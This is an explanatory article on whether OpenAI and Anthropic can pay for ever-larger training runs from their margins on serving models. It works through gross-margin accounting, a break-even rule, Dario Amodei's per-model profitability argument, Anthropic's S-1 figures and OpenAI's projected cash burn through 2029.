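# Whether frontier AI companies can pay for ever-larger training runs from the margins on serving their models

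## How revenue from running models can pay for training new ones

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, whereas Google can draw on its advertising business. These companies use computer chips both to train new models and to serve finished ones. Training means running enormous calculations over text and other data until the model performs well. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the model to answer users' requests. Customers pay only for serving, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to fund the next model from what remains of those payments after the cost of serving, or from investors.

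### What comes in and what goes out

Customers pay in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Businesses and software developers mostly pay by the token, a chunk of text (often part of a word) that the model reads or writes, so their bills rise and fall with use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.95 billion for the third quarter of 2026, mostly from customers who pay by the token, with a smaller part from subscriptions. OpenAI has a far bigger consumer business. ChatGPT had close to 900 million weekly users in December 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Many pay nothing, and OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some of them.

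How customers pay affects the company's margin. With metered access, revenue and serving cost both rise with usage. On a flat subscription, someone who uses the model all day pays the same as someone who opens it twice a month, and can easily cost more to serve than they pay.

Sevilla and colleagues, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's total revenue was $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. They estimated that over the same period it spent about $4 billion on computing to serve users, $1 billion on the staff who run the products, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on legal, office and administrative costs. These costs exclude research and development, which they put at about $15 billion for the whole of 2025. Of that, $8.3 billion went on computing (experiments as well as final training runs), $4.6 billion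 on staff and about $1 billion on data, including fees to human experts. They worked from press reports and visa filings, and the split of staff between running models and building them is their best guess.

### Gross margin, operating profit and cash

Gross margin is the share of revenue that remains after the direct costs of serving customers:

gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) / revenue

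OpenAI's margin for the GPT-5 period comes to about a third, which Sevilla and colleagues round to 30%. Ordinary software companies have margins of 60% to 80% because supplying another copy of a program costs almost nothing, while each additional answer from a model adds to the cost of running it.

Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, including training, research, staff and sales. A company can have a respectable gross margin and still make a large operating loss, as OpenAI did in 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026). Revenue was $13.07 billion and the cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, leaving $5.57 billion, a gross margin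 of about 43%. Sales and marketing alone cost $5.73 billion, administration $1.57 billion, and research and development $19.18 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Even with no spending on research and development, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion that year.

Cash burn is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what it takes in, and it can differ widely from the company's reported net loss. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of about $80 billion but a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from a non-cash accounting charge, because the company's shares rose in value and it had to revalue notes that convert into shares. Operating results can also differ from cash flow, partly because companies pay staff in stock, which is an expense but uses no cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s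 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter, yet Sacra, a research firm, puts its operating cash flow for the first nine months of the year at positive $6.6 billion.

Gross margin leaves out a lot, but investors watch it closely, mostly because the cost of training a model does not rise with each new customer. The newsletter Obsolete made this point against Zitron, who has argued that AI companies lose money on their typical customer. A company can grow until it covers even a very large fixed cost if its customers bring in more on average than they cost to serve, but if they bring in less, growth makes it run out of cash sooner.

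Some argue that training isn't an ordinary fixed cost. SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) treats it as part of the cost of goods, and several of Obsolete's readers argued that a model loses most of its value within months, once a competitor ships a better one. That seems right, but it doesn't show that companies lose money on each customer. Training costs recur, but they don't rise with the number of users, so adding users at a positive margin helps pay for them. Whether growth can cover them fully depends on the size of the training bill.

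### Why two companies' margins may not compare

Accountants have some freedom over which costs count as direct. A column in The Information, a technology news outlet, about the coding startup Cursor described how some startups record part of their serving costs as marketing. This raises the gross margin without changing the total loss.

The choice of which serving costs to count matters for OpenAI mainly because of its free users. According to figures that Sevilla and colleagues collected, OpenAI spent over $8 billion on serving in 2025, of which only about $4.5 billion went to paying users. Its margin on $13.1 billion of revenue is 33% if all serving costs are subtracted (they use $8.8 billion) and about 66% if only the cost of serving paying users is subtracted. The audited margin, 43%, is between the two. OpenAI's internal "compute margin" uses the more flattering method, subtracting only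 the cost of running models for paying users (Fortune, 2025).

It is not entirely clear where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had put it under sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, because that line had grown so suddenly. The Information reported in April 2026, as quoted by Obsolete, that OpenAI includes it in direct costs by default, while Anthropic lists it separately. The audited accounts better support The Information's report. Of the $17.2 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. But its total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than the reported cost of serving its models, so it probably records some of that cost elsewhere. The Information reported gross margins of around 40% for both companies in 2025. If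 it is right about how they account for free users, Anthropic's margin would be lower under OpenAI's method.

Sales through cloud providers make AI companies' revenues hard to compare. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell AI models to their own customers and keep a cut. When a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). American accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the customer relationship and answers for the product, or only an agent. Two companies with the same business can reach different answers.

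Booking sales through cloud providers gross rather than net raises the gross margin as well as revenue, because Anthropic lists the providers' cuts under sales and marketing, according to The Decoder. In a hypothetical case, a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $20 and serving costs the AI company $40. The company would report $100 in revenue and a 60% gross margin if it booked the sale gross, or $80 and 50% if it booked it net. It has $40 left after these costs under either method.

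Using the same accounting method for both companies would change the figures substantially, but Anthropic's revenue would still be higher. Semafor cites an estimate that OpenAI's annualized revenue would rise by up to $8 billion if it booked gross. Axios reports that Anthropic's would fall by 6% to 10% if it booked net. At the time, annualized revenue was roughly $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

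OpenAI's margin also depends on how its payments to Microsoft are counted. OpenAI has paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a long-standing agreement. Sevilla and colleagues left this out of their 30% margin because they considered it a division of profit between two firms that has little to do with the cost of running a model. They concede that standard accounting would include it, which would lower the margin to roughly 10%. Anthropic's accounts give a single line for "compute and infrastructure". As Sacra points out, that line covers more than serving, so nobody can calculate a gross margin from it.

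### The break-even rule

How high does the margin have to be? Suppose a company spends an amount C on computing in a year. A share s of it goes to serving, so serving costs sC and training costs (1 − s)C. Suppose also, for now, that serving compute is the only direct cost. The gross margin m is then (revenue − sC) / revenue, which rearranges to

revenue = sC / (1 − m)

Revenue covers the whole computing bill when it is at least C. Dividing both sides by C gives s / (1 − m) ≥ 1, and therefore

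m ≥ 1 − s

The gross margin must be at least 1 − s, training's share of compute. A company that uses 60% of its compute for training needs a gross margin of at least 60% on revenue from the other 40%.

Each dollar spent on serving brings in 1 / (1 − m) dollars of revenue. Subtracting that dollar leaves m / (1 − m) dollars for training.

| Gross margin | Revenue per $1 of serving | Training it can support | Training it can support if other costs take 30% of revenue |
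|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.43 | $0.43 | nothing |
| 50% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 70% | $3.33 | $2.33 | $1.33 |
| 85% | $6.67 | $5.67 | $3.67 |

Each additional percentage point of margin funds more training when the margin is already high. At a 30% margin, one more point funds about 2 cents of extra training per dollar spent on serving. At 85%, it funds about 48 cents. Accounting disputes therefore matter, because moving a cost to another line can add a few points to the margin and make it look as if there is much more money for training than there is. The margin in the formula has to cover all serving, including free users. With OpenAI's 66% margin on paying users alone, each dollar spent on serving seems to support $1.91 of training, but with its 33% margin on all serving, the figure is 49 cents.

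The last column of the table adds the costs that the simple rule leaves out. If staff, sales and administration take a share k of revenue, each dollar spent on serving supports only (m − k) / (1 − m) dollars of training, and the break-even margin rises to 1 − s(1 − k). For a company that splits its compute evenly, a k of 30% raises the break-even margin from 50% to 65%. That k is realistic, since operating costs in the GPT-5 estimate come to 28% of revenue. These costs also explain why Sevilla and colleagues found that OpenAI roughly broke even in those months before counting research spending (their central estimate is an operating margin of −5%). Research also requires salaries and data, and on Sevilla and colleagues' numbers for 2025, each dollar of research computing came with about 80 cents of other research costs.

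By this rule, OpenAI needed a 49% margin in 2025, because it spent $8.8 billion on serving and $8.3 billion on research computing, making training's share about 49%. Its margin was 33%, which left revenue about $4 billion short of the computing bill alone. During the GPT-5 months, gross profit was around $2 billion, while OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Which research belongs to which model is partly arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues say, and some of that money will also have helped later models. But GPT-5 had only four months to recover its development costs before a successor replaced it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

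### How fast the training bill has grown

The computing used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year, and the total increase over the period is roughly 10,000-fold. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, in part because chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023.

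These rates describe individual training runs. A company's total compute spending, which also includes serving and experiments, can grow at a different rate, but it has not lagged far behind. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the margin and the split between serving and training stay the same, revenue has to grow as fast as compute spending to keep covering the same fraction of it.

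Companies expect larger training runs to pay off because more compute has so far consistently produced better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made this argument repeatedly, VKTR reports. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute to train the next one, a loop that Epoch AI also describes. Even a model that never earns back its own cost can win customers, attract investors and produce research that is useful for the next model.

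## The case that serving margins can carry training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that frontier models already earn back what they cost. On this view, companies lose money because in any given year they collect the income from one model while paying to train a much larger one.

### Each model as a separate business

In one of Amodei's examples, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the following year. The company spends $1 billion that year training the successor, so it reports a loss of $800 million. If the successor also earns twice its cost while the company spends $10 billion on the model after that, the loss grows to $8 billion, even though the first two models each earned twice what they cost to train.

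Amodei gave a version that includes serving costs in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, stressing that the numbers were stylized and not Anthropic's own. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to serve, a gross margin of 75%. After the training cost, the model has made $2 billion. But the company spends $10 billion on the next model the same year, so it loses $7 billion.

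The example generalizes. Suppose each model earns a gross profit of r times its training cost, and each costs g times as much to train as the one before. In a year when the company earns from a model that cost T and trains the next for gT,

profit = rT − gT = (r − g)T

A model pays for itself if its serving margin exceeds its training cost (r above 1), but the company makes money only if that margin also exceeds the cost of training the next model (r above g). In the example, r is 3 and g is 10. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are actually growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, with one new model a year, the company in the example would lose only $0.5 billion.

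So "every model is profitable" is a much weaker claim than "serving can pay for training". Patel objected that a lab that stopped training to collect its profits would have the best model for only about two more months. Amodei replied that g has to fall. Compute is tripling every year, but he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by 10% to 20% a year, so spending on training must level off at some point. With g close to 1, an r of 3 would make the company very profitable. That may well be right about the long run, but it implies that somebody else has to cover the shortfall until then.

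It also assumes that r holds up once training levels off. Patel doubted this, because what a lab can charge depends on how good the alternatives are, and rivals might catch up. Amodei compared AI with cloud computing, where high entry costs have left three or four large providers, all profitable, and argued that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, so competition should leave their makers some margin. Amodei allowed that this might not hold if AI systems learn to build new models by themselves, because the expertise could then spread through the whole economy, and it is unclear who would still have an advantage.

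### Half the compute for training

Amodei's other argument doesn't depend on growth ending. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half for training and half for serving. The $50 billion of serving compute brings in $150 billion of revenue, which leaves $50 billion of profit after the whole compute bill.

The example's 67% gross margin is well above the 50% that the break-even rule requires of a company that trains with half its compute. But the example leaves out staff, sales and office costs, which would use up the entire profit if they took a third of revenue. In the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 months, these costs took 28% of revenue, even without research staff. At that rate, $8 billion of the $50 billion profit would remain.

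Amodei justifies spending half on training by arguing that returns to training are logarithmic, so each doubling of compute brings roughly the same improvement. Raising training's share from 50% to 70% would give the company 1.4 times as much training compute, and Amodei thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good in serving or in hiring better engineers. Patel disagreed, arguing that when progress is fast, a lab should spend more than half and forgo the profit. Amodei also expects companies to compete by raising their research budgets, which makes the 50% look more like a guess about how rivals will behave than a conclusion from his argument.

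The company doesn't fully control the split in any case. It has to buy the compute in advance, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. In the example each dollar of serving brings in three dollars of revenue:

| Revenue customers want | Compute for serving | Compute left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | none |
| $120 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
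| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $180 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Profit and training move in opposite directions, which is why Amodei told Patel that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand". Demand would have to fall a third short to wipe out the profit in this example, but that is a small margin for error in an industry where, by Amodei's account, revenue can multiply within a year. Amodei said a company that bought enough compute for a boom in mid-2027 could go bankrupt if the boom came in mid-2028.

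The case therefore assumes that every generation of models will repay its cost, including the far more expensive ones still to come, and that companies will forecast demand well when they buy compute.

### Anthropic's accounts

Outsiders can now check some of this using Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. A week later it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table gives the main figures. "Other running costs" covers all costs except compute, including staff, sales and the share of revenue that cloud providers keep.

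| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other running costs | Operating result | Revenue per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | over $5 billion | loss of over $8 billion | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $8.0 billion | loss of $0.69 billion | $1.82 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | profit of $0.97 billion | $2.08 |
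| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.7 billion | loss of $0.57 billion | $1.72 |

The compute line includes training, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO*, so the last column shows directly whether revenue covers all compute, even if the gross margin is unknown. Anthropic's revenue fell far short of its compute costs in 2025 but has comfortably exceeded them since, because sales grew far faster than compute spending. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs had quadrupled, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

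To make a profit, a company that passes the compute test must also cover its other running costs. At Anthropic, those costs took 44% of revenue in the second quarter, which still left 8% over. Revenue from customers therefore covered all of Anthropic's costs for those three months, including training.

The cash figures are better still. Parekh reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had become one of the leading AI developers while using less than $10 billion of the money it had raised. Cash from operations stayed positive in the third quarter, at about $2.7 billion, despite the operating loss. These figures somewhat overstate the strength of the business, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Those shares dilute existing shareholders, who in effect pay part of the wage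 bill.

Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion has little bearing on whether serving margins can pay for training. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to the same kind of non-cash revaluation that produced the large loss in the first half.

### Why the third quarter went the other way

Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by 47% and compute costs by about 77%. Nolan reports that Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

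Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Even with those charges, it would have made about $1.1 billion if compute had stayed at 48% of revenue.

Only the compute costs matter for whether serving can pay for training. The company's adjusted operating margin helps isolate them because it excludes stock pay and the donation charges. That margin fell from 19% to 15%, but adjusted profit rose slightly, from roughly $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, because revenue was higher.

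The second of the two quarters fits Amodei's theory of profit well, because Anthropic earned more than it had planned when demand beat its forecast. In May, according to the news aggregator TensorFeed, the company told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Revenue came in $0.7 billion higher, and profit was $974 million.

The third quarter fits the theory less well. In the theory, a company that has bought too little compute serves more customers, trains less and becomes more profitable. Anthropic instead bought extra compute at a premium, and its margin fell. The accounts combine serving and training, so some of that compute may have gone to each. Still, buying too little compute at first can also be expensive, it seems, at least for a company that won't let its research shrink.

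Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. This should improve its margin, but it also requires Anthropic to forecast demand years ahead, and its spending commitments now total about $895 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives two possible interpretations of the slowdown in sales. Growth may stay exponential, in which case Anthropic can easily pay for these commitments, or demand for products such as Claude Code, its programming agent, may be close to saturation.

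The evidence since then favors growth. In late November Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, compared with an annualized $68 billion in the third quarter. Lorica still warns against extrapolating from programmers, who have been unusually eager customers and may respond to cheaper software by building more of it. An insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process. Many of Anthropic's large customers can also cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end, which makes demand harder to forecast.

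### What an 85% margin would imply

After the filing, Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, highlighted a much higher margin of 85%. It is unclear which costs, or even which sales, that figure covers. Compute alone took 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third, so the figure must leave out training. It may also leave out the cost of serving free users, which The Information has said Anthropic lists separately.

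Suppose that it does cover all serving. The break-even formula then gives the split, because serving's share of compute equals (1 − m) times revenue per dollar of compute:

second quarter: 0.15 × 2.08 = 31%

third quarter: 0.15 × 1.72 = 26%

Training and other research would have taken the remaining 69% of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter and 74% in the third. Given its other running costs, the company could have devoted about 73% of its compute to training in either quarter before making an operating loss. On these numbers, it was just under that limit in the second quarter and just over it in the third.

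This is a considerably larger share for training than the half in Amodei's stylized example. If Anthropic did split its compute evenly, its margin on serving would have been 76% in the second quarter and 71% in the third, and the 85% would have to describe something narrower, such as paying customers only. Even if all its compute had gone to serving, the margin would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Serving looks profitable under any of these assumptions, but the size of the training budget is very uncertain. For the third quarter, it would be about $4.9 billion with an even split and $7.3 billion with an 85% margin.

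Anthropic's practice of booking cloud sales gross raises its margin only slightly. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its first-half revenue, according to Lorica. But if net booking would cut total revenue by 6% to 10%, as Axios reported, an 85% margin would drop only to about 83% or 84%.

### How long a model earns

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Lorica gives the same share for the third quarter, counting models released in the six months before September. That is at least $13.6 billion from new models in the quarter.

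A rough calculation suggests that the new models could have repaid their training within a quarter. Anthropic spent about $11.9 billion on all compute from October 2025 to June 2026, when it was developing most of these models. If half of that went to training, the training cost was about $6 billion. If compute spending was split the same way in the third quarter, the new models' gross profit that quarter was about $9.6 billion. Other splits change both numbers, but the gross profit stays larger, because a higher training share also implies a higher margin on serving. If the new models also have to cover their share of Anthropic's other running costs, they take nearly two quarters to repay their training. That is still quick, and close to the pattern Amodei described, in which models pay for themselves while the company roughly breaks even.

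The 80% figure doesn't mean that older models stop earning after six months. New models dominate partly because Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. First-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, nearly all of it from models that counted as old by the third quarter. Those models brought in at most $3.4 billion in the third quarter, so their revenue fell by at least 25% in half a year, and possibly by much more.

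Even the slowest decline that fits these figures would halve a model's revenue within a year. A company therefore has to cover a model's cost from current sales instead of planning to recover it over many years, as it might with a factory.

Treating each model as a separate business also has a weakness when models are replaced so quickly. Some of the $13.6 billion came from customers who had been paying for an older Claude model and switched. Amodei's accounting credits all of that revenue to the new model. Lorica applies a stricter test, asking whether each generation brings in enough additional demand to justify its cost. This may be too strict, since a competitor might have taken many of those customers if Anthropic had released nothing new. The choice of method makes little difference for the 2026 models, because quarterly revenue rose by about $12 billion between the first quarter and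 the third. It would matter a great deal if sales stopped growing, since each new model would mostly take over its predecessor's revenue. Higher margins or investors would then have to cover any increase in training costs.

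## The case that they cannot, and OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2029

OpenAI already relies on investors to pay for much of its training. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts its expected 2026 revenue at about $35 billion, so the company would spend more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in. These figures are leaked projections that OpenAI has shared with investors, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

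### How the forecasts grew

The Information had already reported three longer forecasts. The table shows their yearly figures, taken from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), alongside the two new forecasts. Negative numbers are cash burn, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Early 2025 forecast | September 2025 forecast | Early 2026 forecast | December 2026 forecast |
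|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| Total, 2025–2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |

The Information gives the second total as $115 billion, a difference due to rounding. In about a year, the expected burn through 2029 grew more than sixfold, while the forecast for 2030 hardly moved. The early 2026 version requires OpenAI's cash flow to improve by $90 billion from 2029 to 2030. OpenAI's revenue forecasts rose as the expected burn grew, and its 2025 revenue slightly beat them, so the misses have been on costs.

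Compute spending drove both revisions. In September 2025, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted, and $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). It also planned to spend nearly $100 billion on its own data centers and chips by 2030. Owning them should eventually make serving cheaper, but OpenAI has to spend the money first. By early 2026, it had raised its 2026 training budget again, to $32 billion, and planned to spend about $65 billion on training in 2027.

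Those training budgets were larger than all the revenue OpenAI then expected, which was $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027. OpenAI would therefore have needed outside money even if serving its models had cost nothing.

OpenAI's projections look better over the whole period to 2030, but still fall short. The company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models, with nearly $440 billion, or 66%, going to training. The break-even rule therefore requires a gross margin of 66%, or 76% if other costs take 30% of revenue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected margins of 52% to 67%.

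Forecasts from the second half of 2026 are higher still. In a July presentation seen by the Financial Times, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that this was down from the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May, but the early 2026 forecast totals $179 billion for the same five years. OpenAI also expected to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by 2030. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI avoids the upfront cost, though the partners presumably expect to recover it from OpenAI's later payments.

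OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue over those five years, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Under its own plan, revenue would fall slightly short of compute and infrastructure spending, even before staff costs. Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times its compute costs in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI, since some of the infrastructure may still be in use long after 2030.

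The December forecast moves some of the cash burn from 2027 to 2026 but changes the two-year total little, from $82 billion in the early 2026 version to $85 billion. OpenAI now expects about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, $43 billion more than it did early in the year, but expects to burn only $17 billion less in 2027. About 60% of the extra revenue would therefore go on extra spending.

OpenAI's projection of $105 billion in revenue next year may not be realistic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue. Revenue of $35 billion for the full year would leave about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, which is also an annual rate of about $50 billion. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that OpenAI expects little growth between September and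 December, followed by a year in which revenue triples.

### The margin and the losses

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of its 46% target. Its serving costs quadrupled that year. The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and developer access exceeded OpenAI's expectations, so it had to buy more expensive computing capacity on short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

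Still, the missed target explains only a small part of OpenAI's losses. Another 13 points of margin on $13.1 billion of revenue would have added $1.7 billion, while OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development. The margin has since recovered somewhat, to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to gentic.news.

OpenAI's audited operating loss for 2025 was $20.92 billion, but headlines have also given other figures for its losses. Zitron reports a net loss of $60.35 billion, of which $38.53 billion was attributable to OpenAI itself and the rest to other holders. Both exceed the operating loss because of a $41.55 billion non-cash charge, which has no bearing on whether serving can pay for training. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) explains that before OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, its investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary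 shares. These counted as a liability in OpenAI's accounts, so the company had to book a charge when they became more valuable.

OpenAI's cash burn of about $8 billion in 2025 understates what it cost to run the company, because the operating loss was far larger. Stock pay, which Sevilla and colleagues put at $6 billion, accounts for almost half of the gap. Unpaid bills may explain some of the rest, since OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

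OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The table adds loss figures from Dina, gentic.news, Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* and Rolfes' *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook. The adjusted figures exclude stock pay.

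| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted operating margin | Operating loss with stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion | −122% | $9.3 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | −150% | $12.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | −109% | $13.5 billion |

The third quarter had the least negative margin of the three but the largest loss. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 in additional costs. The loss will start to shrink only when that figure falls below $1. Bloomberg attributes the rebound partly to aggressive price cuts, which win customers but make it harder to raise the margin on serving.

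OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026). To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn almost $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters, more than its adjusted operating losses. Some of that money probably goes on equipment or advance payments, which use cash immediately but enter the operating result later.

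### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Amodei and Altman have both argued that each model pays for itself. OpenAI's annual losses don't refute this argument, which Sevilla and colleagues tested on GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they grouped together everything it sold between GPT-5's launch on August 7, 2025 and its replacement by GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI first earned more than $1 billion in a month in July and ended the year with annualized revenue of $20 billion. From these figures, they estimated that revenue over the period averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion in total. They estimated the cost of serving at about $4 billion by allocating OpenAI's serving costs for the whole year in proportion to revenue.

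Their first version, in January 2026, estimated the gross margin at 48%. In March, new information led them to raise their estimate of serving costs, which lowered the margin estimate to about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Their finding that the bundle roughly broke even before research costs is less certain, with an interval from −30% to 10%.

The $5 billion of development costs set against GPT-5's $2 billion gross profit is OpenAI's research and development spending from April 2025, when it released an earlier reasoning model, o3, until GPT-5's launch. In the example Amodei gave Patel, a model's gross profit is three times its training cost, whereas GPT-5's was about 0.4 times its development cost. At the rate it was earning gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover that cost, but it had only four. Even a 45% gross margin would have produced a gross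 profit of only $2.7 billion.

The choice of period is partly arbitrary. But GPT-5 could have paid for itself only if it accounted for less than half of the research spending in those four months and none of the research spending before April, which seems unlikely.

The GPT-5 result may not hold for 2026. Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute costs in 2025 either, but its newer models seem to have earned back their training costs within one or two quarters. GPT-5 is good evidence that a leading model can fail to earn back its cost, but weaker evidence about the models OpenAI sells now.

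Sevilla and colleagues don't think such losses are necessarily alarming. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023, and investors accepted this because they expected profits later. OpenAI expects to burn more than that in 2026 alone, and Uber didn't have to replace its product every few months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that some investors may worry that research costs will grow along with revenue, so that growth alone would not produce a profit.

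### Outside estimates

Deutsche Bank projected that OpenAI would have $143 billion of negative free cash flow through 2029, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's $34 Billion Burn*. The estimate seems to start in 2024, since US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a burn of over $140 billion from 2024 to 2029 in a letter to OpenAI. OpenAI's own early 2026 forecast for those six years is higher than the bank's, at $228 billion.

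HSBC's estimated shortfall of $207 billion by 2030 is the money OpenAI would still have to find after counting its expected revenue and the funding already available to it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would cover more than half of that, but its spending plans have grown too. The Milwaukee Sun reports that OpenAI is on track to use up the $122 billion by 2028. A rough calculation gives a similar date. OpenAI had about $40 billion at the end of 2025, so the new money would bring its total to $162 billion. Burning $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 would leave $77 billion, less than the $85 billion it had forecast burning in 2028.

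Rolfes estimates that OpenAI would break even with a gross margin of 54% at its current revenue of roughly $30 billion a year, or 42% if revenue reached $100 billion. The required margin falls because some costs stay fixed as sales grow. These estimates can't include training at anything like the current scale, so the first-quarter margin of 39% is further from break-even than they suggest. In Rolfes's own breakdown of that quarter, costs other than serving were about $8.8 billion, or 154% of revenue. A 42% margin on $100 billion would leave $42 billion for everything except serving, but OpenAI had planned to spend about $65 billion on training alone in 2027.

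### Could OpenAI simply spend less?

The best reply to this argument is that OpenAI's losses are an investment it chooses to make and could stop making if investors lost patience. In the early 2026 forecast, the training budget was larger than the cash burn in both 2026 ($32 billion against $25 billion) and 2027 ($65 billion against $57 billion), so with no training and the same revenue, OpenAI would have had cash left over in each year. Over the period to 2030, cutting training by about 40% would have removed the net burn.

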